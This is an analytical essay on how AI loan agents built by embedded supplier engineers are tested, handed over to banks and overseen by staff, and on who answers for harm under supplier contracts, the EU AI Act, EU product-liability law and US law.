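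Tests go out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose that when the engineers wrote the tests, the bank assumed a single applicant needs €900 a month for living costs, and it later raises the figure to €1,050. An applicant who had €400 left each month now has €250 and cannot afford a €300 repayment. The right answer has changed from approval to refusal, but the test file still lists approval. An agent that follows the new policy will fail the test, and a hurried programmer may change the agent to give the old answer. Even AI developers have to correct their tests. In September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly.

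The reasons behind the settings are easy to lose. For example, an FDE might instruct the agent to ignore the second page of statements from a certain bank because that page repeats the first month's salary, which had made some applicants' incomes look twice as high as they were. A new employee who does not know this may delete the instruction to tidy up.

Staff turnover makes such losses likely. If each trained employee has a 20% chance of leaving every year, a bank that relies on one person has a 49% chance of losing them within three years. With three trained people, the chance of losing all of them in that time is about 12%. The real figure is probably higher, because an employer that hires one person with scarce skills may then hire the others too.

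Finally, people can start approving an agent's actions out of habit. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it work without having to approve each action themselves in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

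That is a fair reading for programmers, who often find out within minutes that their code does not work. A credit officer gets slower feedback. A bad loan may take a year to go wrong, and an applicant wrongly refused will probably borrow elsewhere, so the officer never learns of the mistake. With so few chances to notice errors, officers may start approving everything without the increase in interruptions that Anthropic saw.

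The bank can measure this by planting errors. Each month, it could add 20 recommendations that its specialists know to be wrong, and make sure that none reaches a real applicant. If the officers catch 12 of the 20, the best estimate of their catch rate for such errors is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 72 of 120 over six months, the range would narrow to about 51% to 69%. The bank could then decide whether that is good enough or the officers need more time.

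### Self-sufficiency or long-term support

Amazon and Anthropic plan differently for what happens when their engineers leave. Amazon promises that customers' engineers will first observe its forward-deployed engineers, then build alongside them and finally run the system on their own. Customers are meant to get the working system, a map of their data, architectural documents, runbooks (step-by-step instructions for running the system and handling faults) and trained "internal champions". Francessca Vasquez, who leads Amazon's unit, told CIO Dive that groups of five or six engineers work in 45-day sprints, and that AI agents remain in place to help after the engineers leave.

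If a project to build a bank's loan agent lasted only one or two sprints, the engineers would leave before many borrowers had missed a payment, so nobody would yet know whether the agent's recommendations were good. The bank's staff would have to find that out without the engineers.

Amazon argues that its approach keeps expertise in the customer's code instead of in the heads of people who may leave. That works better for facts, such as which of three databases holds an applicant's current address, than for judgement. The code can preserve the rule about the lowest month's income for years, but a person has to notice that the rule is unfair. The agents that remain also need somebody to supervise them, so they only partly replace the engineers.

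Anthropic instead plans for its venture, Ode, to support customers such as community banks over the long term. An engineer who comes back every month would see the first defaults and could rewrite the tests when the lending policy changes. But the bank's staff would have less reason to learn to do this work themselves, and the engineer advising the bank on whether it still needs help would work for the firm selling that help.

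Both organisations are too new to show how well their customers manage after a year or two. Amazon's promise is more attractive for a bank with a good technical team, provided the engineers stay long enough. A bank with two overworked IT employees would probably be safer with long-term support than with runbooks they have no time to read, but it would still need somebody who can judge whether the support is good.

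### The "intelligent customer"

British nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses the country's nuclear sites, expects every operator to be an "intelligent customer". An operator may hire contractors, but it remains responsible for safety, so it must keep enough expertise of its own to know what work it needs and why, to specify and supervise that work, and to judge the results.

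Dounreay, a nuclear research site in northern Scotland, shows what can happen otherwise. In 1998 a digger cut a power cable, and part of the site lost electricity. Inspectors then audited the whole site and made 143 recommendations. They found that reorganisation and heavy reliance on contractors had weakened the operator's own technical and management base so much that it was poorly placed to decommission the site. The operator had gradually lost the people who could have seen the problem.

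European banking supervisors apply the same idea to outsourcing. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines warn banks not to become "empty shells" and tell them to keep enough skilled people to oversee their suppliers. For the loan agent, the bank needs a credit specialist who can recognise a bad recommendation, an engineer who can run the tests and change the agent's permissions, and a manager with the authority to stop it. Their expertise can be less deep than a nuclear site requires, because a faulty loan agent is far less dangerous.

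A small bank may not recover the cost of these people. The agent saves ten minutes on each of 36,000 applications a year, or 6,000 hours, which is worth €270,000 at €45 an hour. If the in-house expertise costs €100,000 a year, it uses up more than a third of that saving before the bank has paid for the model or the services firm. A bank with 6,000 applications a year would save only €45,000, less than half the cost of the expertise. It should probably share the specialists with other small banks or do without the agent, because without specialists the project would look profitable only because nobody was checking it.

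### What a sound handover contains

Amazon's list is a good start, but it covers what the customer receives more fully than what the customer can do. The bank should also get:

- The test cases and the software that runs them, with the right to use both on another developer's model, and a named credit specialist who updates the answers when lending policy changes.
- A record of every important setting, with the reason for it and the person who approved it. The line about the second page of bank statements would have an entry here.
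- A full list of the agent's credentials. The bank replaces any that belonged to the engineers and removes those that the agent no longer needs.
- A history of past failures, including the ones that the engineers fixed before launch.
- A calendar for reviewing limits, testing monitors and planting errors, and a rule for when a new model version needs a full retest.
- Written instructions for stopping all or part of the agent, with enough trained staff to process applications by hand for a few days.
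- A plan for leaving the supplier. EU rules on banks' digital resilience already require one for technology services that support critical or important functions.

Someone outside the project should compare the documents with the software. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a method that could help by scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without running the agent. At the bank, an inspector might find that the code lets the agent email applicants without approval, although the documents require an officer to read every message. Inspecting the code would not show whether officers actually read the messages, so the bank would still need the planted errors.

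The best test of a handover is a rehearsal. For the last month of the project, the bank's staff would run the agent while the FDEs watched. The staff would move the agent to a new model version, change one lending rule together with its tests, and stop the agent for a day. The FDEs would also introduce a fault, such as an expired connection to the credit bureau, without telling the staff what it was. The bank could hold back part of the services firm's fee until its staff had handled all this without help. If they could not, finding out before the FDEs left would cost the bank much less than finding out afterward.

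## Who answers for harm under contracts and law

Suppose the bank's loan agent refuses the freelance translator because of the rule about her lowest month's income. An engineer from the services firm wrote that rule, and a credit officer approved the refusal. If she complains, someone may have to reconsider her application, pay a fine or compensate her. Supporters and critics of embedding mostly argue about what the supplier's engineers can do. A third view is that the customer, here the bank, should answer for the harm no matter who built the system, because it chose to use AI for lending.

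There are good reasons for this view. The bank profits from the loans, knows how a wrong refusal harms an applicant, and can switch the agent off. A developer with a million business customers cannot know how each of them uses its model. If customers could pass the blame to a supplier, they would have less reason to check what they buy.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is often the customer. But a bank may choose to use AI for lending while the engineer chooses how the agent calculates income. If the engineer gets that calculation wrong and the bank has no way to recognise the mistake, the bank is not the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

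### The developers' standard contracts

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts mostly put responsibility on the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether Claude's output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the output.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, go further for the company's own agent products. The customer decides what access and authority an agent gets, is responsible for its actions, and must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. Customers who use OpenAI's financial services product also remain responsible for the decisions they make with it.

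| | OpenAI services agreement (May 2025) | Anthropic commercial terms (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise about quality** | The services will match their documentation | None; the services come "as is" |
| **Normal limit on damages** | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| **Exceptions to the limit** | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Indemnities |
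| **Lost profits and other indirect losses** | Excluded, with a few exceptions such as gross negligence | Excluded |
| **Outsiders' claims the developer covers** | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| **Outsiders' claims the customer covers** | Claims related to its applications, its content or its misuse of the services | Claims related to data it provides or to certain forbidden uses |

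An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider makes a claim against the other party. OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month limit and still excludes indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*.

The limit on damages could prevent the bank from recovering most of its loss. Suppose a fault in the agent causes 100 extra bad loans in a year and the bank loses €6,000 on each, €600,000 in total. If it pays the developer €1,200 a month for model use, it could recover at most €14,400, about 2% of the loss. The bank would also have to show that the fault breached the contract, which is difficult when the developer never promised accurate output.

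A supplier can defend such limits. A developer that charges a bank €14,400 a year cannot insure every loan the bank makes, and without a limit it would have to charge far more or refuse to serve banks. That defence is weaker when the supplier also designed the system and charged hundreds of thousands of euros for that work.

### Contracts for the engineers' work

Both developers wrote these standard terms mainly for access to models and software. Anthropic's terms do not mention engineers who build a system at the customer's office, and neither do its *Service Specific Terms*, which add rules for things like beta products and models adapted to a customer's data. OpenAI's definition of its services includes "developer services", which might or might not cover an FDE's work.

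The Deployment Company and Ode do not appear to have published their terms, so a customer's most important protection may be in a contract that outsiders cannot read. By contrast, Amazon Web Services states in its service terms that it makes no guarantees about professional services that other companies sell through its online marketplace, so a customer would have to take any complaint to the company that did the work.

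If a services firm copied the 12-month limit, the bank's protection would shrink over time. Suppose the bank paid €800,000 for the project and then €2,500 a month for support. Just after the project, the limit would cover the €600,000 loss. Eighteen months later, when many of the bad loans have come to light, the limit would be only €30,000, the fees for the previous year.

Under OpenAI's wording, the limit depends on the fees paid before the event that gave rise to the liability. The bank could therefore recover more if an engineer made a mistake near the end of the project, when it had already paid most of the fee, than in the second week, when it might have paid almost nothing. A fixed limit, such as twice the price of the whole project, would avoid this problem.

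The loan agent fits the definition of a customer application in OpenAI's agreement, because it is the bank's software and connects to OpenAI's models. If the translator sued OpenAI over a rule that OpenAI's own engineer had written, a literal reading of the indemnity clause would require the bank to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees, without any limit. A court might reject that reading, and a separate services contract could rule it out. The bank should ask for that exclusion in writing before the engineers arrive.

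Large customers can get better terms, though a mid-sized bank has much less bargaining power than the American government. California State University's contract with OpenAI (2026) cancels all click-through terms, the standard conditions users accept online. OpenAI's agreement for American federal agencies, which the government approved in April 2026, removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. It also lifts the limit on damages for deaths and injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. But agencies must promise that their applications will not lead to third-party claims against OpenAI, so removing the indemnity may reduce their risk less than it appears to.

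If a subcontractor does the work, another contract applies. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require companies that do such work on its behalf to test the security of code before it goes live, keep the evidence for at least a year, and be able to trace any action that needs special access back to a named person or an approved account. Records like these would help show who changed a setting.

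However, the subcontractor owes these duties to OpenAI, and they concern security rather than fair lending. It must report a security incident to OpenAI within 24 hours, but it may not tell the customer unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. OpenAI may want to avoid several companies giving a customer conflicting accounts. But an engineer working in the bank's office might know about a breach before the bank does and not be allowed to mention it. EU privacy law does require a company that handles personal data for the bank to tell it about a breach of that data without undue delay. The bank could also require direct notice in its own contract.

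These clauses settle how the bank and its suppliers divide the cost. They don't bind the translator, who signed no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the law determines what the bank and its suppliers owe her.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. One company can be both, such as a bank that builds a loan agent for its own use.

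The provider of a high-risk system has the heavier duties. It must manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documents and instructions, make the system keep logs, and test its accuracy and security. For credit assessment, the provider can check its own compliance without hiring an outside body. The people who built the loan agent may therefore also certify it, so the problem of builders judging their own work remains largely unsolved.

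The Act has an exception for systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but it probably wouldn't cover the loan agent, even if a supplier argued that the agent only prepares files for a credit officer. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and the agent uses personal data to assess each applicant's finances.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much.

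Under Article 26, the bank, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant. Under Article 27, the bank must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the agent for credit decisions.

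The two articles divide responsibility sensibly in simple cases. If the officer's screen does not show that the agent failed to open a bank statement, the provider designed the screen badly. If the screen shows the problem but a manager gives officers only three minutes per application, the deployer has not supported its overseers. The customer-responsibility view therefore holds only for the second failure.

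### Who is the provider of a custom system?

A company that buys finished recruitment software can usually identify the provider from the maker's name on it. The provider is less obvious when a services firm builds an agent for one bank. It might be the firm, which develops the agent and supplies it for first use, or the bank, which has the agent developed and may put it into use under its own name.

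The second reading would suit services firms, because they could build high-risk systems without being providers. Under it, a bank with few technical staff would also be responsible for documents that only the engineers could write. A court might therefore look at who actually decided the agent's purpose and design. The parties should agree in the contract who the provider is before work starts, although regulators may reject an agreement that does not match what the parties did.

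Article 25 can also make a different company the provider later. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose.

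After the engineers leave, the bank might raise its estimate of living costs from €900 to €1,050. The provider should have expected such updates, so the bank would remain only a deployer. But the bank might also let the agent refuse loans below €5,000 without an officer's review. If the original assessment assumed that an officer would review every case, the bank has removed that human oversight and probably becomes the provider.

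A company can also become a provider, almost by accident, if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A bank does this when a branch manager pastes loan applications into a general chat assistant and asks which applicants to accept. The original provider must then normally cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out such uses.

Replacing the model is harder to classify. If the services firm's assessment includes a procedure for testing new versions, a routine update should not count as a substantial modification. Without such a procedure, the update might count as one, even if the developer forced it by retiring the old model. If an FDE returns to make the change at the bank's request, it may also be unclear whether the FDE or the bank modified the system.

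The developer has duties no matter who builds the agent. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must give anyone building on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access the provider needs. When the developer also controls the services firm, both sides of that agreement belong to the same group, so the bank should ask to see the agreement.

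### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready.

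Systems already in use before the new date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that starts using its agent in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply if it started a month later. The bank would also have a reason to put off improvements, including a safer model, if they might count as a significant change.

Other EU rules already apply. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, consumers have the right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The lender must provide both, whoever supplied the software. Under the EU's rules on banks' digital resilience, a bank that uses an outside technology company likewise remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations.

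Privacy law can also apply to a supplier. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily. EU law allows such decisions only in limited circumstances. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, whereas the loan agent works inside the bank on the bank's instructions, so the bank would more likely be the decision-maker. But if officers approve almost every recommendation within seconds, the bank may struggle to show that a person made the decisions.

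The AI Act gives the translator no right to compensation. Regulators can enforce most of the duties described here by fining companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, then withdrew it in 2025. People who want compensation mostly have to rely on privacy law, anti-discrimination law or their country's ordinary negligence law.

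### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a stronger claim for some kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or causal link that seems likely.

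The translator would not benefit from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. The bank could not use it to recover its bad loans either, because only individuals can claim.

By contrast, if the health insurer's agent wrongly recommends refusing an operation, the insurer follows the recommendation, and the patient's condition gets worse, the patient has suffered a physical injury. The patient could claim against the manufacturer of the agent, and perhaps against the developer if a defect in its model caused the harm. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. A limit on damages in the insurer's contract would not reduce the patient's claim, because the directive forbids manufacturers from contracting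 out of their liability to injured people.

The lawyers would probably argue about causation. A manufacturer might say that the employee who confirmed the refusal caused the injury, especially if the instructions required a careful review. The patient could answer that the product was defective because its design encouraged people to agree with it. Courts have not yet ruled on such a case under the new rules.

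Responsibility also depends on the "manufacturer's control". Under the old directive, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. Under the new one, it remains liable for later defects that come from software, updates or modifications within its control, and for failing to provide updates the product needs to stay safe. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a change, or if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

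After its engineers leave, a services firm that can still update the insurer's agent may be responsible if it fails to fix a dangerous fault. A firm that hands over all the code and gives up its access can more easily argue that it no longer has control. The directive might therefore encourage firms to leave early, even where long-term support would be safer. But leaving would not free the firm from liability for a defect already in the agent at handover.

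A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer too. Suppose the services firm built a tool that only summarises medical records, and the insurer later made it recommend refusals without telling the firm. The insurer would probably answer for harm from the new purpose. If an FDE made the change or the firm agreed to it, the firm would find it much harder to argue the modification was outside its control. The customer-responsibility view therefore works best when the customer acted alone.

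### American law

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known US case on suppliers of decision-making software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers that used Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not apply to it because it only sold software and its customers made the hiring decisions.

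In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the case to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent, meaning that it legally acted for them, if they had handed it their traditional task of screening out candidates. A vendor whose software merely applied an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does, would not be an agent. In May 2025 she let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated.

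The reasoning is a problem for the view that the customer is responsible, since it allows both the employer and its supplier to be liable. A services firm might be at more risk than an ordinary software company if its engineers design the criteria as well as the software. OpenAI's agreement says the company and its customer are independent contractors and not agents, but such a clause might not help much against a claim by someone outside the contract, because Lin looked at the task that employers had allegedly delegated.

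Lending has its own rules, so *Mobley* would not settle a case about the loan agent. If the bank lent to Americans, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require it to give refused applicants specific reasons. The act's definition of a creditor includes anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. That might cover a services firm that keeps adjusting a lender's agent, but a firm that delivered the software and left would have a stronger defence.

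Colorado's 2024 AI law required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, developers must give customers documentation about systems that influence important decisions. Deployers must tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer a way to correct data and ask for human review. The change moves Colorado from a general duty of care towards disclosure and appeal, and the customer that deploys the system owes most of the duties to the affected person.

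Bank regulators are the most consistent in holding the customer responsible. The Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators stated in joint guidance in 2023 that hiring an outside company does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. Under the guidance, the bank should investigate the supplier before hiring it, negotiate access to information, monitor the work and plan for the relationship to end. Although the bank remains responsible, regulators can also examine some suppliers directly under the Bank Service Company Act.

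In April 2026 the regulators replaced their long-standing technical guidance on managing the risks of financial models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology was changing so quickly. Banks must still manage the risks of these AI systems, but they have less detailed advice on how to test something like the loan agent.

### Three versions of the loan agent

The table compares three versions of the European bank's agent. In the first, the bank builds it on a developer's model. In the second, a firm controlled by the developer builds it, as the OpenAI Deployment Company might. In the third, a standalone firm such as Ode builds it. The row on injuries applies to systems such as the insurer's agent, since a refused loan alone would not qualify.

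| Duty | Built by the bank | Built by a developer-controlled firm | Built by a standalone firm | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explain and review refusals** | Bank | Bank | Bank | When a hurried approval stops counting as a human decision |
| **Provider's duties, from December 2027** | Bank | Firm if it supplies the agent under its own name; perhaps the bank if the agent carries the bank's | Same as for a developer-controlled firm | Who the provider is when a firm builds a system for one customer |
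| **Deployer's duties, from December 2027** | Bank | Bank | Bank | How much time and training overseers need |
| **Documentation of the model** | Developer | Developer | Developer | How much the developer must disclose about each update |
| **The bank's own losses** | Bank, apart from a limited claim against the developer | Bank, apart from what its contracts let it recover | Bank, apart from what separate contracts with the firm and the developer let it recover | What the firms' unpublished contracts cover |
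| **Compensation for physical injury** | Customer as manufacturer; developer if its model was defective | Firm; developer if its model was defective | Firm; developer if its model was defective | Whether the system caused the harm if an employee made the final decision |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches professional services business with $4B investment* (2026) describes the Deployment Company as a subsidiary. A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so the bank could not assume that OpenAI would cover the firm's liabilities. The bank could ask OpenAI for a guarantee, and OpenAI would find it harder to justify refusing because it controls the firm.

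With a standalone firm, the bank is more likely to face two suppliers that blame each other. Ode could say that Claude misread a payslip, and Anthropic could say that Ode gave Claude a bad scan. In the press release announcing the firm, Anthropic also described its own engineering staff as "embedded directly within" the new firm's team. If one of them wrote the faulty income rule, responsibility might depend on whether Ode or Anthropic was directing that person's work. The bank can avoid some of this trouble by making one company answer for the whole system and leaving that company to recover its costs from the other.

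### Liability and the ability to prevent harm

The party that must answer for a harm is often not the one that could have prevented it. The bank answers to the translator in all three versions, but the income rule was easiest to correct when the engineer wrote it. Once the rule is in place, the error is harder to notice, because an officer with six minutes per application sees the refusals one at a time and each looks plausible.

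Other failures can be prevented most cheaply by a different party. If the model misreads a common type of payslip, the developer can correct it once for every customer, while each bank would have to find its own workaround. If a manager sets a quota that makes officers approve everything, only the bank can change it. In theory the bank can use its contracts to make other parties pay for their mistakes, but low limits on damages weaken the pressure on those parties to prevent them.

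Suppose two more days of testing would cost the services firm €3,000 and reduce the chance of the €600,000 loss from 10% to 2%. The testing would save €48,000 on average, far more than it costs. But if the firm's liability is limited to €30,000, the testing would save the firm only €2,400 on average, less than it costs. The firm might still do it to protect its reputation. The bank would gladly pay for the two days if it knew they were needed, but it hired the engineers to make that kind of judgment.

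If the services firm were liable for everything, a bank could recover its losses on every bad loan and would have little reason to give its officers enough time. It would be better to divide liability by who controls each part of the configuration. The firm could answer for the instructions and tools until the bank has tested and accepted them, and for hidden mistakes in them for perhaps two years afterwards. The bank would answer for staffing, lending policy and any changes it makes alone.

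Developers have considerable power to intervene but no matching duty to do so. Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, and its terms exclude liability for any losses the suspension causes. For models it designates as "covered", Anthropic can also, for safety purposes, keep and review a customer's requests, even if it had agreed to keep none, which could help it detect dangerous misuse. But these rights do not oblige Anthropic to look for unfair refusals.

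A legal duty can also fall on someone who cannot carry it out. The AI Act will require the bank to monitor the agent, but if the only employee who could run the tests has left, the bank can be fined without the translator being any safer. Regulators could check for this before harm occurs by asking the bank to show, during an inspection, that its staff can run the tests, explain a refusal and stop the agent.
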